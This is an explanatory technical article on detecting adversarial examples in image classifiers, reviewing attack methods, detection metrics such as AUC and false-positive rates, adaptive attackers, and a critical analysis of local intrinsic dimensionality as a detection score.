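# Single-score detection of adversarial examples: can one number separate them from benign inputs?

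## Adversarial examples, detectors and how detection is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. The standard case is an image classifier, a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Someone who can compute how the output responds to each pixel can change the label of a correctly classified photograph by adding a pattern so faint that a person comparing the two pictures may see no difference. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the printouts with a phone, and found that the classifier still got a large fraction of them wrong. Ordinary noise causes far fewer errors, even when it is much stronger.

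*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) recounts that early attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly mostly failed, and that by 2017 researchers had turned to detecting them instead. A detector usually leaves the classifier unchanged and inspects each input, so that the system can refuse suspicious ones. The simplest kind computes one number per input and flags the input when that number is unusual. Whether one number is enough depends partly on what counts as success, so readers need to know what a published percentage measures before they can interpret it.

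### What counts as an adversarial example

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition of an adversarial example. Given a distance d, a limit ε and an input x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c, an input z is an adversarial example for x if d(x, z) ≤ ε, z is a valid input (for example, every pixel value is between 0 and 1), and the classifier's top label for z is not c. In a targeted attack, the top label must be a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand.

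This definition requires the attack to have worked, but not every paper does. Kurakin and colleagues call every image their methods produce adversarial, whether or not it is misclassified, and at small perturbation sizes their one-step attack only halved the classifier's accuracy. A detection rate measured on all these images therefore includes detections of images that the classifier still labelled correctly. Benign inputs are those that nobody has altered to mislead the model. Some studies also include images with random noise in this group, to check that a detector does not merely respond to noise.

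The meaning of the limit ε depends on how one measures distance. If δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, the L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the L2 distance is the Euclidean length of δ, and the L-infinity distance is the largest absolute change. A few attacks use L0, the number of pixels changed. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. Shifting every value by 0.03 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.03, an L2 distance of about 1.7 and an L1 distance of about 92. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 makes all three distances 1. An L-infinity limit of 0.03 therefore allows the faint overall shift and forbids the large change to one value, while an L1 limit of 1 does the opposite. Testing a detector on attacks under one limit doesn't show how well it detects attacks that only another limit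 allows.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offer a reason why such small changes are enough. A linear model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by ε·m·n. The effect on the output therefore grows with n, while the L-infinity distance stays at ε. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them.

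### The attacks

The trick became the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here J is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and y is the correct label. The attacker uses the gradient ∇J to find which way to move each pixel to increase the error. FGSM takes a single step. Some papers write FGM, for fast gradient method. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) uses that name for a family with L1, L2 and L-infinity versions, and the L-infinity version is FGSM.

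Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small steps of the same kind and clips the image back to within ε of the original after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) runs the same loop from random starting points within ε of the original, often many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that these runs end at very similar loss values wherever they start, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

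FGSM, BIM and PGD limit the perturbation to a fixed size ε, while other attacks look for a small change that is enough to alter the label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the classifier as linear, takes the shortest L2 step to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) ranks pixels by their influence on the target label and alters the most influential ones a few at a time. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reports that JSMA produced a chosen wrong label 97% of the time on handwritten digits while changing about 4% of the input values.

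The Carlini-Wagner attack matters most for what follows. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built versions for several distances; the L2 version searches for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(highest other logit − target logit, −κ)

Logits are the raw class scores that the network turns into probabilities, and c is a constant that the attack finds by repeated trial. The difference inside f becomes negative once the target label's logit is higher than all the others. With the confidence parameter κ at 0, f stops falling at that point, so the search then only shrinks δ, and the resulting example is barely classified as the wrong label. With κ at 20, f keeps falling until the target logit leads by 20, so the model assigns the wrong label with high confidence. High-confidence examples also tend to work as transferred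 examples, which are made on one model and used against another.

The elastic-net attack (EAD) of Chen and colleagues adds a penalty of β times the L1 distance to the same formula, which favours changes concentrated in fewer pixels. At β = 0 it reduces to Carlini-Wagner. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with two existing attacks, one of which only queries the model's outputs, so testers don't have to tune anything. They ran it on more than 50 published models and nearly always measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. They propose it as a minimum test for new defences, but it targets the classifier and does not try to evade a separate detector.

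### From features to a decision

A detector takes features of the input, such as its pixels, the activations inside the network or the logits, and condenses them into a score. It then flags or accepts the input depending on how the score compares with a threshold. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined in 2017 runs the classifier 30 times on the same image, each time with a random part of the network switched off (a technique called dropout). The 30 outputs are the features, and their total variance is the score. The detector flags any image that scores above 0.02. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of benign images.

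The simplest design uses one score with one threshold, and people still propose new versions of it. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) presents a detector called SWM-AED. With its threshold at 0.1, it reached detection accuracies above 75% for most of the attacks tried, but not for BIM or a single-pixel attack.

Other detectors compute several scores and pass them to an auxiliary classifier, a second, usually small model trained on labelled benign and adversarial examples. *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning*, a survey by Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), describes a detector that uses two scores, dropout variance and an estimate of how densely training data surround the input. A logistic regression learns a weight for each score and turns the weighted sum into a probability. The combination reached 85–93% accuracy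 and beat either score alone. The survey also describes a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of dimension around a point, estimated from distances to its nearest neighbours. This detector computes one LID estimate per layer of the network and combines them in the same way.

A network can also be trained directly to tell adversarial inputs from benign ones, without a hand-made score. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) records which units of a classifier respond strongly to an input, links them according to the classifier's computations, and trains a second network on the resulting graphs. For each attack on CIFAR-10, the training set had 800 benign and 800 adversarial graphs. When the same attack was used in training and testing, accuracy, F1 and AUC all exceeded 96% (F1 and AUC are explained below).

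Papers often conflate single-score detectors with auxiliary classifiers, because a logistic regression or a detection network also produces one number and compares it with a threshold. A single score such as dropout variance has a formula that is not fitted to any attack, and one can set its threshold from benign data alone, at the value that 1% of benign inputs exceed. An auxiliary classifier learns its weights, and even the direction in which each score counts as suspicious, from the attacks in its training set. If a new attack lowers a score that the old one raised, the single threshold fails, but an auxiliary classifier retrained on the new attack can reverse the sign. Its success is therefore little evidence that the score works on its own. Bulusu and colleagues note that detectors trained on labelled attacks usually perform better, but may overfit and do badly on attacks that their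 training data did not represent.

### Rates, curves and what they hide

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. If a high score indicates an attack, lowering the threshold raises both rates. The ROC curve plots one rate against the other for every possible threshold. The area under that curve, the AUC, is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random benign one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance, and below 50% adversarial inputs tend to score as more normal than benign ones.

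F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), where precision is the share of alarms that are real. It is high only when both precision and recall are high. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the least informative of these measures. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful, if it never raises a false alarm, or worthless. They ask authors to report at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

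A detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks when its false-positive rate is held low. Suppose that benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and adversarial scores a normal distribution with mean d and variance 1. The difference between a random adversarial score and a random benign one then has mean d and variance 2, so the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An AUC of 99% requires d/√2 = 2.326, or d = 3.29. Holding false positives at 1% requires a threshold of 2.326. Adversarial scores exceed it with probability Φ(3.29 − 2.326) = Φ(0.964), or about 83%, so the detector misses about 17% of attacks. If the misses are independent, an attacker who can submit four different images has slightly better than even odds of getting at least one through. With an AUC of 95%, which many papers would report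 as a success, the same calculation gives a miss rate of 50%.

Real scores need not be normally distributed, and the loss can be smaller or larger than this. But the cause is the same for any distribution. The AUC averages the detection rate over all false positive rates, including rates of 30% or 60% at which nobody would run a detector.

A low base rate of attacks also makes a detector's alarms less reliable. In the same example, lowering the threshold to 1.645, halfway between the two means, lets the detector catch 95% of attacks with 5% false positives. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, then 100,000 inputs include 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 95, and 99,900 benign inputs, of which it flags 4,995. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, about 1.9%. Returning to the stricter threshold raises this share only to 7.7%, with about 83 real alarms and 999 false ones.

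Attacks are rarely this scarce in test sets. Ben Hmida and colleagues, for instance, test on 200 benign and 200 adversarial CIFAR-10 images per attack. A detector with 95% detection and 5% false positives has an F1 of 95% on an even split, but under 4% when one input in 1,000 is an attack. The AUC, the detection rate and the false positive rate do not depend on the mix, which is a good reason to prefer them to F1. They still don't measure how much harm each kind of error does. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026), which addresses the related problem of finding networks with hidden malicious behaviour, acknowledges this limitation in its own AUC and accuracy figures. *NeuroTrace* reports both the detection rate at 1% false positives and the false positive rate at 95% detection.

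### What the attacker knows

All of these figures describe a detector's performance against a particular set of attacks, and they depend heavily on what the attacker knew. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge, or oblivious, attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. A perfect-knowledge, or informed, attacker knows the detector, including its parameters, and tries to fool both it and the classifier, which is called an adaptive attack. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute detector on other data, attacks it, and hopes that the resulting adversarial examples also fool the real one.

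Carlini and Wagner tested a scheme in which Grosse and colleagues retrained a digit classifier with an eleventh class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, the scheme detected 98.5% of attacks when the Carlini-Wagner attack was oblivious to the detector. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network itself, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. With limited knowledge, using a substitute trained on a separate half of the data, they succeeded 98% of the time.

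Success against an oblivious attacker is thus the weakest of the three claims. Many adversarial examples usually lie within the limit for each image, and an oblivious attack returns one of them without regard to the detector. A high detection rate shows only that the examples this attack returns usually have abnormal scores. Other adversarial examples, equally close to the original, may have normal scores. An informed attacker searches for these, typically by adding a term to the attack's objective that reaches zero once the score falls in the benign range. Whether any detector could rule them all out is a theoretical question. A detector that fails against an oblivious attacker will also fail against better-informed ones, because they can use the same attack.

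The term "white-box" can leave unclear how much an attacker knows, because it often refers to knowledge of the classifier alone. Ben Hmida and colleagues train detectors on white-box attacks and test them on black-box ones, and vice versa. This is a fair test of whether a detector works on new attacks, but none of the test protocols they list includes an attacker who knows about the detector.

A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove that a detector is robust, because the attack may have been poorly designed. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on the dropout detector treated its variance score as one more logit, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The variance is computed from probabilities, which change on a very different scale from logits, so the search could not balance its goals. They then changed the objective to optimize for the target label on many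 randomly thinned copies of the network at once, and fooled the detector 98% of the time.

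## What local intrinsic dimensionality measures, and why an attack might raise it

The dropout score depends on the classifier's outputs, while local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) depends on where an input lies among other inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space, but almost every point in that space looks like static. Pictures of real digits differ in far fewer ways, such as slant and stroke width, and researchers often model them as lying on a curved surface (a manifold) within that space. The surface's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions within it. This number can vary from place to place, and LID measures it around a single point.

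### From volume growth to a dimension

Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8. In m dimensions volume grows as r^m, so two radii and two volumes are enough to recover the dimension:

m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

With data, one can count points instead of measuring volume. If 10 points lie within distance 1 of x and 80 lie within distance 2, the expansion dimension is m = ln 8 / ln 2 = 3.

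LID replaces the counts with probabilities. Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of x. Comparing the radii r and (1 + ε)r and letting ε shrink to zero gives

LID(r) = r · F′(r) / F(r)

where F′ is the derivative of F. It is the percentage by which the expected number of neighbours grows when the radius grows by 1%. The LID of x itself is the limit of this quantity as r goes to 0. If F(r) = C·r^m, the formula gives m at every radius, so a point on a flat surface that the data fill evenly has a LID equal to the surface's dimension. Real data are less regular, and LID is usually not a whole number. The definition also requires F(r) to be positive at every radius above zero, which means that there must be some chance of finding data arbitrarily close to x.

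### Estimating LID from neighbours

Nobody knows F for real images, so LID has to come from a sample. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, applied maximum likelihood to the distances between close neighbours. Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues, in *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2015), reached the same kind of formula from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. Under mild conditions, F behaves like a power of r close to zero: F(r) ≈ F(w)·(r/w)^LID for distances r below a small radius w. The probability density of a neighbour's distance is then proportional to LID·(r/w)^(LID−1). Multiplying the densities of k observed distances, taking logarithms and setting the derivative with respect to LID to zero gives k/LID + Σ ln(rᵢ/w) = 0. With w set to the distance of the k-th neighbour, the solution is

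estimated LID = −1 / [(1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ/r_k)]

The estimate depends only on the ratios of the distances. For four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 4/4 are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0, their mean is −0.592, and the estimate is 1.7. If the neighbours were at 3, 3.5, 3.5 and 4, the estimate would be 7.2. In a high-dimensional space most of a ball's volume lies near its edge, so neighbours at nearly equal distances look like a sign of high dimension.

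The variance of the estimate is about LID²/k, where k is the number of neighbours, so the standard error is about LID/√k. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018), which proposed LID for detecting adversarial examples, used k = 20 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The standard error is then 22% of the LID. For an estimate of 20, the 95% confidence interval that Amsaleg and colleagues derive is 14–36 with 20 neighbours and 17–25 with 100.

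With 20 neighbours, this error alone could make a single threshold miss most attacks. Suppose that every benign input had an LID of exactly 20 and every adversarial one exactly 30, and that distances followed the power law perfectly. One estimate from 20 neighbours would then separate the two groups with an AUC of about 89%, but a threshold with 1% false positives would catch only about 22% of the attacks. With 100 neighbours, a threshold with the same false-positive rate would catch about 95%. In experiments on artificial data, Amsaleg and colleagues found that estimates stabilise at around 100 neighbours. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator is unstable on small samples, but argue that the classifier they train on many LID estimates more than makes up for this.

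Their 20 neighbours also aren't local. To save computation, they search a random batch of 100 images rather than the whole dataset, and the 20th nearest of 100 lies about as far away as the 10,000th nearest of 50,000. MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, so a batch holds about ten images of each, and the 20 nearest neighbours of any input, benign or adversarial, will normally include several classes. The resulting estimate therefore reflects the layout of a fifth of the dataset as much as the dimension around x.

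Benign inputs would vary in LID even if the estimates were better. In their 2015 paper, Amsaleg and colleagues estimated LID at 10,000 MNIST digits, using 1,000 neighbours for each, and found a mean of 6.3 and a standard deviation of 2.7. Estimation error at a LID of 6.3 should have a standard deviation of only about 0.2, so the digits must differ a good deal in LID. In *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022) found a long tail of high values in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Adversarial examples tended to score higher than benign ones, but not always. The benign inputs in the tail also have the LIDs that are hardest to estimate, because the standard error grows with LID.

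### Distance from the data also raises the estimate

Suppose the four neighbours in the earlier example, at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, all lie on one line through the point. If the point moves 4 units away at right angles to the line, each distance r becomes √(r² + 16) by Pythagoras, so the new distances are 4.12, 4.47, 5 and 5.66. These are much more alike, which raises the estimate from 1.7 to 5.9 even though the data still lie on the same line. Using more neighbours doesn't remove the effect. With very many of them spread evenly over the same stretch, the move raises the estimate from 1 to about 4.7.

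The general case takes one more line of algebra. Let data fill a flat m-dimensional surface evenly, and let x hover at height h above it. Its neighbours within distance r then occupy a disc on the surface of radius R, where R² = r² − h². F(r) is proportional to R^m, and the definition gives

LID(r) = m · (1 + h²/R²)

When m is large, nearly all neighbours lie close to the edge of the disc, so the estimate is close to this value. The height matters only relative to the size of the neighbourhood. The estimate doubles at h = R, rises by 25% at h = R/2 (about one standard error when k is 20), and rises by 1% at h = R/10, which is too little to detect in a single estimate. The true LID of such a point, the limit as r goes to 0, doesn't exist, because there are no data within distance h and F is zero there.

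Outlying points can get inflated LID estimates even when the data has no lower-dimensional surface for them to leave. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation within Tight Localities*, Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues (2022) drew 10,000 points from normal distributions in 2 to 20 dimensions, where every point has the same true LID. With k = 20, the standard estimator gave noticeably higher values for the tenth of the points farthest from the centre. Their own estimator, which also uses the distances between the neighbours themselves, gave about the same values there as elsewhere. This makes it better for measuring dimension, but it may be worse for detecting adversarial examples, because the inflation it removes could be much of what separates them from benign inputs.

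### The off-surface argument

Ma and colleagues explain why an attack should raise LID. A benign input x lies on a data surface S, and its LID is the dimension of S. The attacker may change every coordinate, but S extends in only a few of the available directions, so the adversarial example x′ very likely lies near S but not on it. A connected region around x′ contains points where the classifier fails in a similar way. They call this region the adversarial subspace, argue that it has far more dimensions than S, and take its dimension as the theoretical LID of x′.

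The paper then turns to what one can estimate from the neighbours of x′. Since x′ is close to S, some of its neighbours lie on S, but if most of them did, x′ would probably not be adversarial. The neighbours should therefore come from more than one surface and together span more dimensions than any single surface, and the estimate "can be expected to reveal this".

A toy example shows why they prefer LID to measures of density. An adversarial point and a benign point both have 50 neighbours within a fixed distance, the same mean distance to their neighbours (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92), a smoothed count that gives nearer points more weight. No threshold on these three measures can separate the two points, but the LID estimate is 4.36 for the adversarial point and 1.53 for the benign one. Similarly, neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 have the same mean distance as neighbours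 at 2, 2.5, 2.5 and 3, but the LID estimate is 1.7 for the first set and 5.2 for the second. These examples show that LID can carry information that density lacks, but whether real attacks produce this pattern has to be tested empirically.

Ma and colleagues present the argument as motivation, and none of its steps is a theorem about image classifiers. The best-supported step is the first, that attacks move inputs off the surface. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) proves, for two-layer networks of a standard type (ReLU), that when the data have fewer dimensions than the space around them, a network trained on unaltered data becomes more vulnerable to perturbations that point off the surface.

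Moving off the surface in pixel space can't fully explain why an attack would raise LID, because random noise also moves images off it. If CIFAR-10 images lay on a surface of 30 dimensions in their space of 3,072, about 99% of the squared length of a random perturbation would lie in directions perpendicular to the surface. Ma and colleagues also tested images with noise as large as the attack's perturbations, and the LID scores of noisy and benign images were almost the same at the network's final layer.

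The claim about the theoretical LID of x′ doesn't follow from the definition. F measures distances to the data, and Ma and colleagues assume that the data consist only of benign examples, so the adversarial subspace contains no data, however many dimensions it has. If x′ lies strictly off the surface, its LID is undefined, like that of the hovering point. The argument must therefore rest on the estimated LID.

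The estimate rises only if the neighbours come from several surfaces at similar distances. There is little reason to expect this in pixel space. A perturbation of length 0.1 changes the distance to every other image by at most 0.1, so if the neighbours are 10 or more units away, x′ keeps nearly all the neighbours x had. If those neighbours belong to the correct class, a classifier that votes among them would label x′ correctly, but a neural network can still get it wrong. Neighbours from different surfaces can also lower the estimate. Two at distance 1 on one surface and two at distance 4 on another give 1.4, compared with 1.7 for four evenly spaced neighbours.

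The argument works better inside the network. An attack has to change the later activations a great deal to change the label, so the activations of x′ may lie between classes, far from those of benign images relative to their spacing. Noise of the same size doesn't necessarily have this effect. This fits what Ma and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10, where LID began to distinguish adversarial from benign examples only in the network's last layers. But in this version of the argument, LID measures how unusual the network's response is, which depends on the network and the attack as well as on the geometry of images.

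The argument does not apply to adversarial examples that stay on or very near the surface. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* distinguishes these on-manifold attacks, which a person can notice, from off-manifold attacks, which a person cannot. If x′ is itself a plausible benign input, its neighbours lie around it on the surface as they would for any benign input, so the argument gives no reason to expect a higher LID. The same may be true inside the network for an attack that barely crosses the class boundary, because its activations need not be far from those of benign images near that boundary.

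### Dimension and vulnerability

Ma and colleagues also appeal to a theorem that connects LID with adversarial examples in a different way. *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2016; appeared at a workshop in 2017) studies the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. To fool it, an attacker can pick a training example z with the desired label and move the input x straight towards z until z is the closest training example.

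Suppose that z is the k-th nearest neighbour of x. The theorem states that moving x by a fraction

1 − (2k)^(−2/LID)

of the distance to z, plus an arbitrarily small margin, makes z the nearest neighbour in expectation. For k = 100 the fraction is 41% at a LID of 20, 10% at a LID of 100 and about 1% at a LID of 1,000. The proof draws one ball around x and another around z, each holding half as much probability as a single expected neighbour. Once x has moved far enough, the ball around its new position that just reaches z fits inside the other two combined, so it can't hold more than one expected neighbour. In high dimensions a slightly smaller ball holds far fewer points, which is why a short move is enough.

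The theorem assumes Euclidean distance, a fraction below one half, a number of data points that tends to infinity, and a LID that varies continuously around x. Amsaleg and colleagues tested it on artificial data in up to 1,000 dimensions and on three real datasets. In one, a collection of a billion image descriptors, only 22 of 10,000 inputs needed a larger move than the theorem predicts. The other two, which contained features that deep networks had extracted from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images, were too small for the bound to hold reliably, but the necessary move still shrank as LID rose. Amsaleg and colleagues conjecture that deep networks as classifiers follow the same trend, but they haven't proved it. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) write in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* that researchers still rarely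 examine the assumptions behind such geometric explanations empirically.

A later paper, *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020), extends the theory to search engines that rank stored items by their distance from a query. It covers moves towards and away from a target, with rankings seen from either the query or the target. In all four cases, a higher LID means that a smaller perturbation suffices. The paper's formula gives the perturbation as a fraction of the distance, 1 − (new rank / old rank)^(1/LID). Moving an item from rank 100 to rank 1 therefore takes 21% of the distance at a LID of 20 and 4.5% at a LID of 100.

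Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, derived the full probability distribution of the necessary move and showed that this formula does not guarantee success. In the example from rank 100 to rank 1, moving by exactly the amount in the formula succeeds about 37% of the time at any LID. A 95% success rate takes a move of 32% at a LID of 20, or 7% at a LID of 100, so the necessary move still shrinks as LID rises. The distribution closely matched six large datasets but failed for some searches, probably because a query's nearest neighbours mixed true matches with unrelated items, so their distances no longer followed a single distribution. Ma and colleagues also expect an adversarial example to have neighbours from several sources.

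All of these results concern the LID of the original input. They imply that inputs in high-dimensional regions are easier to attack, but not that an attack raises an input's LID. If anything, they suggest that detection is harder, because the benign inputs that are easiest to attack already have high scores, and the smaller the perturbation they need, the less it moves them off the surface.

### Perturbation size and LID

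Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, address the altered input directly, and set out to supply the theoretical justification that they found missing from earlier work. They consider a benign point a, its perturbed version b, and a benign reference point c. Let s be the distance from b to a, which is the size of the perturbation, and y the larger distance from b to c. With F measured from b, they prove that for a large enough dataset

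ln(F(y)/F(s)) / ln(y/s + η) ≤ LID(b) ≤ ln(F(y)/F(s)) / ln(y/s − η)

where η is a small positive number. Apart from η, both bounds are the expansion dimension from the start of this section, computed from two balls around b, one reaching a and the other reaching c.

They conclude that LID increases with the size of the perturbation. As s grows towards y, the ratio y/s falls towards 1 and the denominators shrink, which raises the bounds. But F(s) also grows, so the numerator shrinks too. If data fill an m-dimensional space evenly, then F(r) = C·r^m and the numerator is m·ln(y/s), so both bounds stay close to m however far b has moved. The inequality is correct, but establishing the trend requires a further assumption about how the data are distributed around b.

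The assumptions are also hard to reconcile with the off-surface argument. Weerasinghe and colleagues require F to be positive at every distance above zero, so there must be benign data arbitrarily close to b. A point strictly off the surface violates this condition. They also require LID to be continuous, so a small enough perturbation barely changes it.

Experiments by Weerasinghe and colleagues do show the trend. They took 50 starting points each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, moved them in the direction that increases the training error, and estimated LID from 100 or 1,000 neighbours. The estimate and both bounds rose with the perturbation. Fewer than 6% of the moves on MNIST and 1% on CIFAR-10 went towards the reference point, which supports the idea that attacks push inputs away from benign data. But they measured perturbations against the distance from a to c, a neighbour of middling rank,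 and went up to 2.5 times that distance, so the largest perturbations exceeded the gap between two different images. The bounds became numerically unstable near zero, and they set that range aside, arguing that a perturbation has to be fairly large to affect a model. However, small perturbations are often enough to fool image classifiers, as the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool show with barely visible changes.

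## The LID detector: layer scores and a trained classifier

If attacks raise LID mainly inside the network, a detector's designer has to choose a layer at which to measure it. Ma and colleagues avoid this choice by measuring LID at every layer and training a logistic regression to weight the estimates. For CIFAR-10, this gives 26 estimates per image. The paper's AUCs of around 99% come from the classifier using all the estimates together, so they don't measure how well a threshold on a single LID value would separate adversarial from benign images.

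Ma and colleagues write that their main goal is to characterise adversarial examples rather than to offer a pure defence, which would need stronger assumptions about the attacker. They call the classifier a baseline, and in the slides for their 2018 conference talk they say they are not "proposing a perfect detection method". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) likewise describes the experiment as a test of whether LID is a good metric for detection. Still, Ma and colleagues did test the method against an informed attacker, and others have treated it as a detector like any other. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), for instance, retests it alongside other detectors.

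### From a batch of images to a vector of scores

Training the detector requires an already trained image classifier and a set of benign images. The procedure (Algorithm 1 in the paper) takes the images in batches of 100 and makes two altered copies of each batch, one in which an attack perturbs every image and one in which every image gets random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbation. The noisy copies count as benign. For most attacks, the noise is Gaussian with a matching L2 length. JSMA changes only some of the pixels, so the noise for it sets an equal number of randomly chosen pixels to their minimum or maximum.

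All 300 images then go through the network. At each layer, the algorithm treats the activations as coordinates, measures the Euclidean distance from each image to the images in the benign batch only, and puts the k smallest distances into the estimator from the previous section. Ma and colleagues chose k by cross-validation, which gave 30 instead of 20 for SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. Batches of 1,000 gave a higher peak AUC against the Carlini-Wagner attack but take longer to process.

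The paper counts layers generously. Pooling and dropout steps each get their own LID estimate, so the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network has 26 "transformation layers": the input, 17 convolution and pooling layers, seven dense and dropout layers, and the softmax layer, which turns logits into probabilities. Logistic regression then learns one weight per layer and a constant:

P(adversarial) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁·LID₁ + … + w₂₆·LID₂₆)))

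These 27 numbers are fitted to the LID vectors of benign and noisy images, labeled 0, and of adversarial images, labeled 1. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) therefore lists the method as supervised.

Unlike a threshold on one layer, the regression can correct for the fact that some benign images have high LIDs in every layer. Suppose that images differ in their general level of LID with a standard deviation of 1, and that each layer adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.3. Suppose also that an attack raises LID by 1 in a late layer and leaves an early layer unchanged. The late layer alone has an AUC of 75%, and the early layer alone has 50%. Subtracting the early estimate from the late one cancels the image's general level and raises the AUC to 95%, so a layer that is useless by itself can still improve the combination substantially.

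### Results when the detector has trained on the attack

For each dataset, Ma and colleagues trained an image classifier on the standard training images. They then discarded the standard test images that the classifier got wrong, trained the detector on 80% of the rest and tested it on the other 20%. The CIFAR-10 classifier was 84.56% accurate, which leaves about 6,800 images for training the detector and 1,700 for testing it, each in benign, noisy and adversarial versions.

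The experiments used five attacks: FGM, JSMA, the Carlini-Wagner attack at low confidence (called Opt in the paper) and two versions of BIM. BIM-a stops as soon as the label changes, while BIM-b always takes all 50 steps and so tends to end well beyond the class boundary. The comparison scores were kernel density (KD), which measures how densely benign training images surround the input in a late layer, and Bayesian uncertainty (BU), the dropout variance described earlier. Each of these was also fed into a logistic regression. Every detector was trained on the same attack it was tested on.

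| Dataset | Attack | KD | BU | KD+BU | LID, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGM | 78.12 | 32.37 | 82.43 | 96.89 |
| | BIM-a | 98.14 | 91.55 | 99.20 | 99.60 |
| | BIM-b | 98.61 | 25.46 | 98.81 | 99.83 |
| | JSMA | 68.77 | 88.74 | 90.12 | 92.24 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 95.15 | 71.30 | 95.35 | 99.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGM | 64.92 | 70.53 | 70.40 | 82.38 |
| | BIM-a | 68.38 | 81.60 | 81.33 | 82.51 |
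| | BIM-b | 98.70 | 97.32 | 98.90 | 99.78 |
| | JSMA | 85.77 | 87.36 | 88.91 | 95.87 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 91.35 | 91.39 | 93.77 | 98.94 |
| SVHN | FGM | 70.39 | 86.78 | 86.86 | 97.61 |
| | BIM-a | 77.18 | 84.07 | 83.63 | 87.55 |
| | BIM-b | 99.57 | 86.93 | 99.52 | 99.72 |
| | JSMA | 86.46 | 91.33 | 93.19 | 95.07 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 87.41 | 87.13 | 90.66 | 97.60 |

*AUC in percent, from Ma and colleagues.*

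LID has the highest AUC in all 15 comparisons, but its classifier uses scores from every layer, while the detectors it is compared with use only one or two scores. A logistic regression on a single score can only rescale it or reverse its direction, and rescaling doesn't change the AUC. The KD and BU figures are therefore close to single-score results, unlike the LID figures. Ma and colleagues don't report results for kernel density measured in every layer, so we can't tell from the table whether LID is the better measure or only benefited from using more layers.

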